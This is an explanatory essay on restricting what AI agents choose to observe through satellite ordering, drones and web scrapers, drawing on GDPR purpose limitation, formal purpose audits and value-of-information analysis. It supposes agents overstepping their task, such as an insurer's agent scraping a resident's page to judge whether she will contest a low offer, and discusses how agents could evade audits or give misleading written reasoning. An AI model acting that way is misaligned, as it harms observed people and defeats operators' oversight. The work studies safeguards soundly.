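# Limiting what AI agents choose to observe with cameras, satellites and web scrapers

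## How AI agents come to choose what is observed

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. Most agents today run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes the basic pattern as a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until it has finished the task. The operator is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and is answerable for it. Sensing tools gather information about the world, and here are mainly cameras, drones, satellites and web scrapers (programs that collect web pages automatically). An observed person is someone a sensing tool gathers information about, usually without their participation.

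For most of the history of cameras, satellites and web scrapers, a person decided where to point them. An operator can now ask a question in ordinary language and let an agent choose the place, day and source to answer it. Lahjouji and Colaco contrast this with a simple language interface, which turns one request into one query that the user could read. A more autonomous agent writes its own queries, decides which sources to combine and retrieves more than it reports, without a human inspecting each action. As agents become more autonomous, privacy rules have to cover more stores of data while the user sees less of what happens in them.

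Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Earth-Agent*, wrote this choice down formally for an agent that analyses satellite data with 104 tools. At each step t the agent picks an action aₜ according to

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | g, mₜ), where mₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ).

Here g is the goal, mₜ is the record of everything the agent has done and seen so far, and π is the policy, the rule that turns the goal and record into a next action. The language model serves as π. To test the agent, Feng and colleagues assembled 248 questions that take 5.4 steps on average. In one version of the test, which gives no guidance about the steps, humans supply only g and the agent chooses every action. Each choice can depend on what the agent observed earlier.

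### From a place name to a satellite order

SkyFi, a company in Austin, Texas, sells images from more than 300 satellite and aerial sources to sectors including insurance, finance, defence and government. On 22 July 2026, it launched a server that connects this catalogue to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools (SkyFi, 2026). Its sample requests include finding cloud-free pictures of Singapore from the past week and ordering a new high-resolution capture of a site.

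SkyFi's technical documentation describes how an agent orders a satellite image. If a user asks for a picture of a harbour, the agent calls a geocoding tool, which turns the place name into a polygon, a list of coordinates tracing the edge of the area. The agent then searches the archive of past images for that area. The customer pays only for the part of an image that overlaps the polygon, and another tool finds any part of the polygon that the image misses. If the archive holds nothing suitable, the agent can order a new observation, which is called tasking. It checks whether a satellite can take the picture in the period wanted, predicts the coming passes and looks up the cloud forecast. A dry run then returns the exact price, the provider and the size of the area, or the reason SkyFi would reject the order. The agent places the order and later downloads the image. For a further fee, it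 can run software that detects buildings, vessels or vehicles in the image.

Three permissions, which SkyFi calls scopes, control what an agent can do. The scope *skyfi:read* lets it search existing images, convert place names, measure areas and read past orders. The scope *skyfi:write* lets it manage saved areas and other resources in the account, and *skyfi:order* lets it place orders and run paid analysis. The scopes group tools by what they do to the account and don't distinguish between places, so the scope that lets an agent order a picture of a harbour also lets it order one of a house.

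A person comes back into the process at payment. Before any charge, the agent must validate the order, tell the customer the full price and obtain "explicit, unambiguous confirmation" that the customer agrees to pay it. The agent may send the order only after this, with a confirmation flag that it sets itself. The server then validates the order again, but SkyFi documents no separate check that the customer agreed. In the company's example, one sentence from the user about standing water in the port of Rotterdam starts the whole process, and after that the user only has to approve two charges. The agent asks the customer to approve the price, but SkyFi documents no step where anyone asks what the image is for. A careful customer can still look at the map and refuse. Archive searches are free, so they need no confirmation.

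SkyFi's rules mostly govern what customers do with an image once they have it. Under SkyFi's *End User License Agreement (EULA)*, customers may not resell an image, pass it to parties on US sanctions lists, use it in a deceptive, defamatory or illegal manner, or portray a person in it in a way that a reasonable person would find offensive. They must also obey the laws that apply to the purchase. No clause lists places or people that customers may not photograph, though the duty to obey the law would cover a purchase that was itself part of a crime, such as stalking. The licence defines the images it covers as those ordered through SkyFi's mobile app or web interface, so it is unclear how the terms apply to an order placed through the agent server.

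### How well agents can plan and interpret

With a marketplace like this one, the agent only has to choose an area, a period and a sensor, and the satellite companies do the scheduling. Agents are becoming competent at the scheduling too. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems on 35 space-planning problems of seven kinds. Each system had two hours per problem to write its own planning program, and a separate checker rejected any plan that broke the physical limits on timing, pointing or resources. Two systems, running on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, produced valid plans for all 35 problems. In four of the seven kinds, the best agent outscored the specialised solvers used for comparison by 1.0 to 7.9 points. In scheduling fleets of 20 to 28 imaging satellites, it scored 72.9 against the solvers' 76.0. Agents did worse at covering a whole region (73.2 against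 86.4) and at taking matched pairs of images for a stereo view (68.9 against 96.1). The sample is small, with only five problems of each kind. Developers have since replaced the models with stronger ones, so the scores probably understate present ability.

Language models are also beginning to do some of the satellite operators' work. *RSure-Agent* (2026) lists recent systems that turn customers' orders into satellite task plans. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (November 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues had a model write the rule that a scheduling program uses to pick its next imaging task, then revise the rule as results came in. Across six scenarios with 50 to 200 tasks, the average value of the observations was 4.3 to 9.6 per cent higher than with the strongest rival method. Some image interpretation is also moving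 into orbit. Nield (2026), in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*, reported on a satellite that recognises what is in its own view, a job that people and software on the ground normally do after the images are downloaded.

People rarely phrase requests the way AI agents need them. A policymaker will ask for areas with severe deforestation rather than a pixel-by-pixel classification of barren land. In *RemoteAgent*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on such vague requests, which raised the share it matched to the right kind of image analysis from 49 to 95 per cent. A language model wrote the requests, so those from real users may be harder to interpret. Carrying out a whole task is harder than choosing the right analysis. In the *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (2026), the best of nine models got 60.8 per cent of 93 environmental mapping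 tasks right when it had to work through a real online service.

To interpret a vague request well, an agent must supply what the operator left out, which can include limits as well as details. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on 288 deliberately incomplete versions of 48 computer tasks, includes a scheduling task in which one version omits the ban on access to certain material. An operator who asks for a damage assessment without mentioning neighbours has likewise left out a limit.

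### Forty roofs after a storm

For example, an insurer might use an agent to assess storm damage to 40 insured roofs. The agent has four sensing tools: an archive of satellite images, a service for ordering new ones, a drone with a camera, and a web scraper. The insurer is the operator. The observed persons include the policyholders, their families, their neighbours and anyone else who happens to be in a garden when a picture is taken.

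The agent turns the 40 addresses into polygons and buys a picture from before the storm. It finds no clear picture from afterwards, so it orders one. According to SkyFi's *FAQs*, existing images start at $15 and new ones at $200, with rates for new images starting at $8 per square kilometre. At that rate, $200 pays for 25 square kilometres. If each roof measures 200 square metres, the 40 roofs cover 0.008 square kilometres, which is about 1/3,000 of the area the insurer has bought, and the rest is other people's property.

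The picture is enough to settle some claims but not others. SkyFi's rule of thumb is that a viewer can reliably see objects 30 to 50 per cent larger than a pixel, so an image with 50-centimetre pixels will show a hole a metre across but not a slipped tile. People are visible at that level of detail, though not identifiable. Automatic grading also makes mistakes. Yao and colleagues' system scored 77 out of 100 on a standard test of building damage in satellite images, on a measure that penalises both missed damage and false alarms. The agent therefore has a legitimate reason to send the drone over the doubtful roofs. It also has a reason to use the scraper, since old property listings and photographs posted by residents may show a roof's condition before the storm. Each of these steps would improve the assessment, but some may still be overreach, which is when an agent goes beyond its permitted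 scope to complete its task without an attacker telling it to.

### Why observing needs its own limits

Many safeguards for agents, including SkyFi's confirmation step, apply to actions that change something, such as deleting a file or spending money. Observing a roof doesn't change it, so people can easily assume, wrongly, that observation is always harmless.

The picture that shows the insurer a damaged roof also shows extensions, swimming pools and parked cars, which can be analysed for other purposes. In 2022 the French government ran AI software over Google Earth data to find pools that residents had not declared for tax, as *Over Fences and Into Yards* (McAmis, Sim and colleagues, 2024) recounts. The insurer could similarly pay for vehicle detection on its storm picture, without a new capture. Data-protection law has a principle against such reuse, called purpose limitation, but the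 original order does not show whether the insurer will respect it.

The person being observed is also absent when the agent makes its choice. McAmis and colleagues surveyed 99 people in the United States and found that most did not know commercial satellites existed. People can usually see a drone overhead and change what they are doing, but they don't notice a satellite. A human seller may be absent too. When the researchers shopped for images of their own campus, one older company required a form and never answered one of the applicants, and another wanted at least $5,000. The cheapest vendor charged about $175 a picture, with no human contact. Forms and sales staff give a person the chance to question an order, even though they were never meant to protect privacy.

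McAmis and colleagues cite a recommendation from CONFERS, a satellite-servicing consortium, that the US government treat imaging from space like photographing public activities on a public street. The comparison is partly reasonable for a single picture of a town. It is less so for a fenced garden, which nobody can photograph from the street, and even less so for an agent that can photograph the same garden again whenever another picture might help. Most of the people McAmis and colleagues surveyed were uncomfortable with the detail that satellites already offer.

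An observation is also hard to undo. The insurer can delete its copy of an image, but by then the agent may have written what it saw into a report or used it to decide where to look next. New images are generally not exclusive to the customer who commissioned them, according to a guide to online tools by Bellingcat, a group of investigative researchers. Other people can therefore order an image that the insurer should never have requested.

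Finally, observations that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose two images show an empty driveway, one on Tuesday and one on Friday, and a scraped post mentions a family holiday. Together they suggest that the house is empty. A safeguard that examines each tool call separately would allow all three observations. Lahjouji and Colaco count this kind of leak among the two least protected risks in their survey.

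### What a restriction can bind

A restriction on the insurer's agent can apply to what the agent observes, why the agent chose a particular step, or why the insurer wants the information. Feng and colleagues' formula helps distinguish these. What the agent observes is part of the action aₜ, which software can read from the tool call. Why the agent chose the step depends on π, the process that led from the goal and the record to that action. The insurer's purpose is not in the formula, because g specifies the task but not what the operator intends to do with the result.

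A rule about the target might limit the agent to the 40 polygons, the month after the storm and images no sharper than 50 centimetres. A program that enforces these limits needs no information about insurance. But if the insurer intended to search the same images for trampolines and raise premiums, the agent would make identical tool calls and the program would allow them all.

A rule about the operator's purpose is aimed at that case. It might require the insurer to state what the search is for, as some police camera systems require of officers. But the insurer can write "storm damage" and look for trampolines anyway. Even an honest statement covers only the insurer's intentions, not the steps the agent chooses.

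Suppose the insurer honestly declares that it wants only a fair assessment of damage, and lets the scraper open public pages that mention the 40 addresses so that the agent can find old photographs of the roofs. The agent instead opens a resident's page to estimate whether she is likely to contest a low offer. The page is on the permitted list, so the problem is the agent's reason for opening it, which neither the page's address nor the insurer's declaration would reveal. A reviewer would have to look at what the agent knew when it opened the page and what it did with the contents. The reviewer would also need some account of what it means for an observation to serve a purpose.

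## When an observation counts as serving a purpose

Under European law, what an organisation may collect depends on what the information is for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people, including a picture of a roof once the insurer can match the roof to a household. Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes. Minimisation depends on purpose limitation because an organisation can't work out which data are necessary without knowing the purpose.

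A vague purpose weakens both principles. In its guidance on building datasets to train AI systems, CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, says that photographs of trains with passengers on board have a sufficiently specific purpose if they are collected to train a program that measures crowding. It considers "development and improvement of an AI system" too vague because it identifies neither the type of system nor what the system will be able to do. By that standard, "assessing storm damage to 40 insured roofs" would probably pass and "understanding our risks better" would not, since almost any observation an agent could make would fit it.

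If an organisation wants to reuse data it already holds, and has neither the person's consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It must take into account the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Suppose the insurer searches its storm pictures for trampolines so that it can raise premiums. Both uses concern the same insurance policies, which counts in the insurer's favour. But it bought the pictures to settle claims, and the new use would cost its customers money, so the new use would probably fail the test. The case for searching the neighbours' gardens is weaker still, because the neighbours have no contract with the insurer. The GDPR sets no weights for these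 factors. The test covers only the reuse of existing data, so it does not govern which new pictures an agent may take for the original purpose.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar phrase, "intended purpose", differently. It means the use that a system's provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends for it, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *When Commercial Drones Go to Work* (Aholainen and Hård af Segerstad, 2026) explains that this purpose helps determine whether the Act covers a drone system and how strictly. It gives the example of a delivery company whose drones use cameras to avoid obstacles and find landing zones, and also film gardens, open windows and children in playgrounds along the way. The system's intended purpose is navigation. Under the GDPR, however, the company is processing personal data as soon as a camera captures an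 identifiable person, and it must justify its own purpose for doing so. A manufacturer's statement that a drone is for inspecting roofs therefore doesn't settle whether an insurer used it properly on a particular flight.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Neither law explains how to decide whether a step served the stated purpose. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) proposed a definition precise enough for a computer to check. They argue that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible. Their main example is a hospital doctor who takes an X-ray and then sends the patient's record to his own private practice, which has a new technique for finding bone damage. US health privacy law lets him send the record for treatment, but he also stands to make money from the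 referral.

For an action to count as serving a purpose, Tschantz and colleagues require only that it is not redundant, meaning that the purpose would be less well satisfied if the doctor left the action out and changed nothing else. Sending the record to a specialist counts as treatment if a second opinion would improve the diagnosis, but it is redundant if the X-ray already shows the problem and a second opinion would add nothing. Requiring the action to succeed would wrongly exclude medical tests that fail to produce a diagnosis, even though doctors order them for treatment. Requiring it to be necessary would wrongly exclude both sending the record and ordering an MRI scan when either could lead to a diagnosis, even though whichever the doctor chooses is plainly for diagnosis.

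They tested the definition on 187 people recruited online, who read about a hospital case worker sharing a patient's record under a rule that allowed this only for treatment. When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95 per cent said he had obeyed the rule. When he had planned only to save the hospital money but the treatment happened to succeed, 71 per cent said he had broken it and 24 per cent said he had obeyed. Most participants therefore judged by the plan rather than the result, although the questionnaire may have encouraged this by telling them what the plan was.

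For the formal version, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and three further elements:

- t(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- r(s, a), a number for how well action a in state s satisfies the purpose;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later satisfaction count for less.

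A strategy σ assigns an action to every state. The value of following σ from state s is

V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ Σₛ′ t(s′ | s, σ(s)) · V(σ, s′).

The first term is what the next action contributes immediately. The second is the average value of everything that follows, reduced by the discount. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value from any state. A strategy resembles the policy π in the satellite agent's formula, except that a strategy depends on the current state rather than the whole record.

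In the doctor's case, the X-ray is clear with probability 0.9. If it is unclear, the private practice's test gives a diagnosis with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12, and taking or sending an X-ray is worth nothing in itself. Suppose γ is 0.9. When the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12 and sending the X-ray first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so sending it is not for treatment. When the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and doing nothing is worth 0, so sending it is for treatment, even if the test then fails.

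The discount rules out pointless steps that delay a diagnosis, but not pointless steps afterwards. A doctor who kept sending the record to his practice after making the diagnosis would lose no value, so the ordinary model would count his strategy as optimal. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which has zero reward and ends the plan. If two optimal strategies match except that one sometimes stops sooner, they discard the longer one. They prove that at least one strategy always remains. The same rule would exclude a strategy in which an agent keeps photographing a roof after completing its assessment.

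Privacy policies restrict purposes in two ways. An "only for" rule limits an action to listed purposes, as when a bank tells its employees to use customer information for business purposes only. A "not for" rule prohibits one purpose without restricting others, as when Yahoo promised not to use the contents of emails for marketing. The insurer might tell its agent to collect images only for assessing storm damage, or not to collect them for setting premiums.

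### The neighbour's garden

Suppose the insurer chooses the "only for" rule, and its agent already has a clear picture of an insured roof. Buying a duplicate would break the rule because it would add nothing. A picture from another angle might reveal a dent, and would then count as serving the purpose, like the doctor's second opinion.

The agent could also look into the garden next door, where fallen branches would show how hard the wind blew. Suppose a correct assessment is worth 100, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of making one from the pictures it already has. Looking at the branches would raise that chance to 90.5 per cent. If γ is 0.999, assessing the roof now is worth 90, while looking first is worth 0.999 × 90.5, or about 90.4. Looking first is therefore part of the optimal plan, so it counts as being for storm assessment. The calculation doesn't include the neighbour's privacy,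 because r measures only how well the agent achieves the insurer's purpose.

The result depends on how much the delay reduces the value of looking first. If γ were 0.9, looking first would be worth only 81.5 and would not be for the purpose. Tschantz and colleagues modelled a similar trade-off for doctors with access to a regional store of medical records, who could spend time reading the record of someone they might treat one day or studying general medical literature instead. When the chance of seeing a given patient was 1 in 10,000, reading the record was justified only if it improved that patient's treatment by about 9,700 times as much as studying would, so the doctor's limited time ruled out almost all such reading. An agent that can retrieve an archived image in seconds, or make several searches at once, gives up much less by looking. Any observation will pass if its value of information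 exceeds the value of what the agent gives up to make it.

A rule about purpose alone therefore permits any observation that helps achieve the purpose. Read literally, the definition even counts against an agent that holds back. If the agent spares the neighbour and assesses the roof straight away, it has chosen an action worth 90 when one worth 90.4 was available. An auditor who compared its whole sequence of actions with the optimal plan would correctly conclude that it was not planning for storm assessment alone, since it was also considering the neighbour.

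A rule of necessity or proportion has to come from somewhere else. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013) note in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* that purpose restrictions don't require an organisation to use as little information as possible. Data minimisation does, but it is hard to say what is necessary when an agent can always satisfy the purpose slightly better. The insurer would first have to decide how accurate an assessment needs to be. If a 90 per cent chance of being right is enough to settle a claim, the look next door is unnecessary. If it is not enough, the agent should prefer the least intrusive way of reaching the required accuracy, which might mean asking the policyholder for a photograph. Aholainen and Hård af Segerstad similarly recommend that drone operators ask whether a less intrusive method would do and consider masking areas they don't need.

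An observation can be necessary for a purpose and still be out of proportion to it. Suppose a tree hides the damaged side of a roof, and the only clear view is from above the neighbour's garden while her children are playing there. The flight may be necessary for an accurate assessment, but a small claim would hardly justify it. Someone has to weigh the benefit to the insurer against the intrusion on the neighbour. The model could include this by subtracting an amount c from r whenever the agent observes property outside the policy. Looking at the fallen branches gains about 0.4, so any c above 0.4 would prevent it. Someone would still have to choose c, and a valuable enough claim would outweigh any fixed amount. Removing certain observations from the set A would give firmer protection. The best plan would then be the best of those the insurer permits, and an audit would no longer penalise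 the agent for leaving the neighbour alone.

### Mixed purposes

So far the agent has had only one purpose, but people often act for several. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) discuss this in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, the technical report that preceded their paper. In one of their examples, Yahoo has promised not to contact children for marketing. It renames its games website because the new name will be easier to market, then tells all its users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Marketing led to the new name, but Yahoo sends the message for customer service, since users would otherwise lose the site. The report treats the renaming and the message as parts of two successive plans, and assigns each action the purpose of the plan in which Yahoo chose it.

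Testing whether someone would have acted differently without a purpose doesn't work when they consider two purposes together. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He would prefer to drive to either city but doesn't have time to drive to both, so he flies to both. Without the meeting, he would have driven to Washington. By this test, his flight to Washington was therefore partly for the meeting, although it took him nowhere near New York. They suggest that he flew to Washington for the lecture, under the constraint that he must not miss the meeting, but leave open how to build that distinction into the model.

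In 2015 the US Department of Justice's *Domestic Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* told the department's agencies, which include the FBI, never to use drones "solely for the purpose of monitoring activities protected by the First Amendment". The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, religion and peaceful assembly. The word "solely" weakened the rule, because any flight with a second purpose fell outside the prohibition. For example, officers could fly a drone over a march to record who attended if they also wanted to monitor traffic.

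Without "solely", the clause would have been an ordinary "not for" rule, which is much stricter. It would still have allowed a rescue flight that happened to film a march, since filming the marchers would not have been part of the plan. A flight to protect the marchers from attack would be a harder case, because officers can't protect a crowd this way without monitoring it. Examining each choice during the flight separately would help. For example, watching traffic explains why a drone is above the road, but not why its operator zooms in on faces. This examination is easier with AI agents than with human pilots, because software can log each tool call.

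In November 2019 the Department of Justice replaced the 2015 guidance with *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, a policy that was still in its manual in January 2026. The department attributed the change to advances in the technology and lessons from the FBI's limited use of drones. The new policy omits the "solely" clause and the 2015 instruction to use the least intrusive means where reasonable. It does not explicitly mention the First Amendment, though it requires agencies to comply with the Constitution as a whole. Agencies may collect information from drones only for a "properly authorized purpose". Other rules define which investigations are authorised, and those rules may still limit the monitoring of protests. Agencies must also weigh the intrusion on privacy and civil liberties against the government's interests. This is a test of proportion, which the planning account lacks, but the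 department that wants the information does the weighing, and the policy gives outsiders no right to enforce it.

### What an audit can establish

Tschantz and colleagues turned their definition into an algorithm called AUDIT. The auditor supplies a model of the situation, with r set to measure one purpose, and a log of states and actions. The algorithm first checks whether the log is possible under the model. It then calculates the best value available from each state, V*(s), and compares this with the value of the action in the log:

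Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ t(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′).

If Q*(s, a) is lower than V*(s), a better action was available. If Q*(s, a) is zero or less and the action was not Stop, the action was redundant. In either case AUDIT returns "true", meaning that someone planning perfectly for that purpose would not have behaved this way. Otherwise it returns "false".

For an "only for" rule, "true" indicates a violation. If the doctor sends a clear X-ray to his practice, the auditor can conclude that he was not planning only for treatment. For a "not for" rule, "true" indicates compliance, because the behaviour doesn't fit the prohibited purpose. "False" is inconclusive under both rules. If the doctor sends an unclear X-ray to his practice, he may want a diagnosis, the fee or both. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and consider it practically impossible to prove that someone complied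 with an "only for" rule.

More records can help an auditor. In the paper's example, the doctor earns 9 for each referral, whether or not the X-ray is clear. The paper treats the honest strategy as also the most profitable, but with these numbers a doctor who cared only about money would refer patients with clear X-rays too, and the auditor would catch him. A greedy but careful doctor would refer only the unclear cases and escape detection. Similarly, the insurer's agent could photograph only gardens that might help it assess a roof, then pass the pictures to the department that sets premiums.

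AUDIT also requires more knowledge than most auditors have. They must estimate how likely each action was to produce each result, and judge the agent by what it knew when it acted. In the tests on medical records, one run on a small laptop of the time took 1.3 to 27 seconds for a model with 1,088 states, and 4 to 70 minutes for one with 16,250. An auditor of the storm assessment could keep the model small by treating each roof separately. Four tools, each used or unused, give only 16 combinations, although the number grows once the model includes what each tool revealed. Estimating how much an unread web page was likely to contribute would be harder than running the computation.

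Assuming that agents plan perfectly causes errors too. An honest agent that opens a useless page by mistake would fail an "only for" audit. An agent that pursued a prohibited purpose clumsily could pass a "not for" audit, because its behaviour would not be optimal for that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues suggest looking more closely at actions that advance a prohibited purpose but are not optimal for any permitted one. They also argue that rules against conflicts of interest are justified because motives are hard to prove. A hospital might forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. The insurer could likewise keep its storm pictures away from the staff and software that set premiums.

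Sometimes people object to how an agent used information rather than how it obtained it. Tschantz and colleagues (2013) handle this by working out the best plan for an agent that can't see the prohibited detail. In their example, an advertising network may not use a visitor's gender to choose between three advertisements. The first is worth 9 when shown to women and 3 when shown to men, the second has the reverse values, and the third is worth 7 for everyone. With equal numbers of men and women, a network that ignores gender should always show the third, because each of the others is worth 6 on average. Looking up the visitor's gender and showing the matching advertisement earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 after the discount for delay. This is more profitable but breaks the rule, and the violation is detectable because a network that ignored gender would have shown the third advertisement.

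The same method applies to the agent that opened a resident's page to estimate whether she would contest a low offer. The auditor would assess her roof properly without that information and compare the result with the agent's assessment. If two roofs had the same damage and the agent assessed them differently according to how combative their owners seemed, it must have used the information. The method can fail when several plans are equally good, because the agent can use the prohibited detail to choose between them without doing any better at its permitted purpose. Tschantz and colleagues propose making the detail optional and burdensome to learn, or requiring the agent to commit to a plan before learning it. The insurer could require its agent to record its method for assessing a roof before it opened any page about the resident.

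### Whether written reasoning helps

Agents that run on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and this seems to show an auditor their plan. For example, an agent might write that it is opening the resident's page to look for old photographs of her roof. Tschantz and colleagues considered a similar situation, in which an auditor can demand an explanation, and proposed using the algorithm to check whether the explanation fits the actions. If the agent downloaded no photographs and searched the page for complaints about other companies, the explanation is false or at least incomplete. If it did download the photographs, the explanation is plausible, but the agent could still have had another purpose.

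A written admission is therefore more informative than a written justification. If an agent writes "she is unlikely to contest a low offer", the auditor has good evidence of a prohibited purpose, but an agent that writes nothing like this may still have one. An operator who trains an agent to write only acceptable reasons may remove the evidence without changing the behaviour.

Auditors have a better option with software, because they can run it again. The 2013 paper sets aside methods that depend on access to the program, since the subject of an audit may be a person. An insurer can restart its agent from the same record with one detail of the resident's page changed. If the assessment of her roof also changes, the agent used that detail, regardless of its written reasoning. The auditor would have to know which detail to change, and would need to repeat the test many times because language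 models give varying answers to the same input.

### Spot audits of camera systems

Examining every observation in this way would require a lot of resources. Zorz (2026) reports in *Who watches the AI watching your street?* that Yusaku Fujii of Gunma University in Japan has proposed unannounced audits of AI systems that analyse footage from street cameras. A local authority would run the AI system behind a firewall controlled by an independent body called the Recorder. Before any result could leave the system, the operator would have to declare which cameras it came from, the period it covered and its purpose. The Recorder would check the declaration against legal rules and enter its decision in a tamper-resistant ledger. The Recorder would have no access to the footage or the results, so that it couldn't become another source of surveillance.

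The Recorder can therefore check whether a declared purpose is allowed, but not whether it is true. In Fujii's example, an operator claims to need footage to find a missing child, the Recorder approves the request, and the operator uses the footage for something else. Auditors can detect the lie only by later comparing the declaration with what the system released. The ledger then identifies the operator responsible. Penalties could include fines, criminal liability and publicity. Fujii's *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the same scheme to cameras on driverless cars and also proposes rewards for whistleblowers.

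Fujii argues that the expected cost of misuse should exceed its expected benefit. If auditors check a fraction p of requests, recognise misuse with probability d when they see it, and impose a penalty F, then a misuse worth B is deterred when

p × d × F > B.

Suppose auditors check one request in 100 and a misuse is worth €1,000 to the operator. To deter it, the penalty must exceed €100,000 if auditors always recognise misuse when they check, and €1 million if they recognise it only one time in ten. Auditors are less likely to recognise misuse when the operator can plausibly deny it, and this happens in the cases that matter most. For example, footage of a child walking home looks the same whether the operator wants to find a missing child or a parent in hiding. Auditors would have to check whether anyone had reported a child missing, because the footage and the declaration wouldn't show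 this.

Fujii has not shown that the audits would deter anyone. In an earlier experiment he put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified 2,218 households. Residents gave favourable opinions, but he did not measure whether they changed their behaviour. He also acknowledges that operators could bypass the firewall or gain influence over the Recorder, and that the system would enforce discriminatory rules just as it enforces fair ones. AI agents raise a further problem, because operators make declarations only when results leave the system. An agent could search a hundred cameras and release a single sentence about one of them. The audits would cover the agent's own choices only if the ledger recorded every camera it searched.

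## Why capable agents observe more than a task needs

An agent that searches a hundred cameras to report one sentence may be working as its designers intended. Researchers in robotics and computer vision treat choosing where to look as part of perception. According to *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), some visual problems, such as working out an object's shape from its shading, have no definite solution for a passive observer but can be solved by one that controls its sensors. *Agents in the Large* (2026) gives the example of Guardian, a patient-monitoring system from the early 1990s that changed which information it inspected as the patient's condition changed. An agent's task determines what it needs to observe, and a broader task can require it to observe more.

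*Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) distinguishes choosing how to sense from carrying out the sensing. An agent can make the choice without doing the sensing itself, as the insurer's agent does when it orders a satellite picture. Any limit on an agent's choices restricts an ability it needs for honest work, so it helps to know what the agent gains from each observation.

### What a look is worth

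The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do at its goal if it sees something before deciding. Suppose the insurer's agent must decide whether to send a surveyor to a roof with a 15% chance of damage. A surveyor costs $200 and always finds any damage. Missing damage costs $1,000, because rain gets in and the claim grows.

Without a picture, the agent can send nobody, at an expected cost of 0.15 × $1,000 = $150, or send a surveyor for $200, so its best choice is to send nobody. With a perfect picture, it sends a surveyor only if the roof is damaged, at an expected cost of 0.15 × $200 = $30. The picture is therefore worth $150 − $30 = $120, and the agent gains from getting it at any lower price.

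Like the planning account of purpose, this calculation leaves out the neighbours' privacy. A $200 satellite picture of all 40 roofs costs $5 a roof. The agent would hold back only if the insurer forbade the picture or added a charge of about $115 a roof for the harm to the people observed.

Real pictures are less informative. If pictures reveal 80 per cent of damaged roofs and give false alarms for 10 per cent of sound ones, relying on them costs $71 a roof: $24 for surveys of damaged roofs, $30 for missed damage and $17 for wasted surveys. Each picture is then worth $79. Perfect knowledge would reduce the cost from $71 to $30, so even after buying one picture, the agent would gain from a second look that showed for certain whether the roof was damaged, if it cost less than $41.

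The value also depends on how uncertain the agent is. A perfect picture is worth most, $160, when the probability of damage is 0.2, because sending a surveyor and sending nobody have the same expected cost. It is worth $20 at a probability of 0.9 and only $8 at 0.01. If each picture cost $15, the agent would not check the roof with a 0.01 probability of damage, but it would gain by checking that roof too if pictures were free. A perfect planner can never expect to do worse at its goal because of a free observation, since it can ignore what it sees.

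A cheap alternative makes observation less valuable to an agent, even without a rule against observing. Suppose policyholders could photograph their own roofs for $20 each, and the photographs were as reliable as a surveyor's inspection. The agent could request photographs of every roof at $20 each, or use a perfect satellite picture to request them only from owners of damaged roofs, at an average of $3 across all roofs. The satellite picture would then be worth $17 per roof instead of $120.

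A more capable agent can have more reasons to look, even if prices stay the same. For example, the fallen branches next door are worth looking at only if the agent can estimate wind strength from them.

### Which observations could help

Howard defined the value of information in 1966. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to tell from a diagram whether an observation could have any value. In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent its goal, and the others represent facts about the world. An arrow into the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. A simple diagram of the storm assessment would contain these arrows:

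- wind → roof damage → first picture → decision
- wind → branches next door
- roof damage → accuracy ← decision

An agent has an incentive to observe X if

V*(with X) > V*(without X),

where V* is the best result it can expect with or without seeing X before the decision. To find out whether the diagram allows such an incentive, first check that X is not an effect of the decision. Then mark the decision and everything the agent already observes apart from X, and look for a route as follows:

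1. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a goal that it affects.
2. From the goal, travel backward along the arrows without passing through a marked node. You may turn and travel forward at any point.
3. While travelling forward, turn backward again only at a marked node.

If a route reaches X, observing X could help. For the branches, the route runs from accuracy back to roof damage, back to the wind, then forward to the branches. If the agent already has a surveyor's conclusive report, roof damage becomes a marked node and blocks the route, so the agent gains nothing from observing the branches. A blurred copy of the first picture doesn't help either, because it depends only on a picture the agent already has. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a program that recommends how much to eat gains from a user's step count, which indicates physical activity, but not from an estimate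 of walking distance calculated from the same steps.

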